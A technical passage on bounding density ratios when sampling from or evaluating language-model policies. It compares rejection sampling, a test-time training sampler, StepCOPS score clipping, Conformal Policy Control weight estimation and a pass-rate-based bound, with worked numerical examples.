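base draws, where δ is a tolerated failure probability. It then examines up to N new draws, accepts each with probability e^(f/β)/(M × estimated Z), and returns an unfiltered base output if it rejects them all. With a coverage coefficient of 10 and δ = 0.01, M is about 591 and N about 14,200. If the assumption is wrong, the output may be far from the target. The sampler still returns one of at most N + 1 base draws, so a cap of about 14,200 holds regardless.

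When output probabilities are available, a method can check the ratios of target to proposal probability one at a time. *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (2026) does this because it treats unbounded ratios as the typical case. Its basic sampler takes a parameter R, builds a string symbol by symbol, and stops when the next symbol would bring the ratio to 2R or more. This keeps the ratio below 2R on the strings the sampler visits but doesn't establish a maximum over all strings.

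Clipping density ratios can change what a certificate applies to. *StepCOPS* (2026) evaluates language-model policies on recorded sequences of actions by multiplying the density ratios of successive steps. It replaces any product above a fixed maximum with that maximum, and acknowledges that its theorem then applies to the clipped score. If the maximum is 100, a sequence that the new policy makes a million times as likely counts as only 100 times as likely. Clipping the score does not change the policy, so the certificate does not cap the policy's density ratio.

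Conformal Policy Control clips the policy itself, so its ratios are limited, but in practice Prinster and colleagues estimate the largest possible weight from a sample. If the actions with the largest weight have a total probability of 1 in 100,000, a sample of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of containing one of them. Kurennoy and colleagues make the same point about their coverage constants, which are maxima over all responses, so the largest ratio in a finite sample does not certify them.

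If all the calibration data come from the safe policy, a measured pass rate could replace the sample maximum. No weight then exceeds β/ψ, where β is now the clipping threshold and ψ is the pass rate when candidates come from the optimized policy. In the three-action example with β = 2, suppose 600 of 1,000 candidates pass. With 95% confidence, ψ is at least 0.574, so the largest weight is at most 3.49, close to the true value of 3.33. Because the search for β tries many thresholds, the confidence level would have to cover all of them at once.
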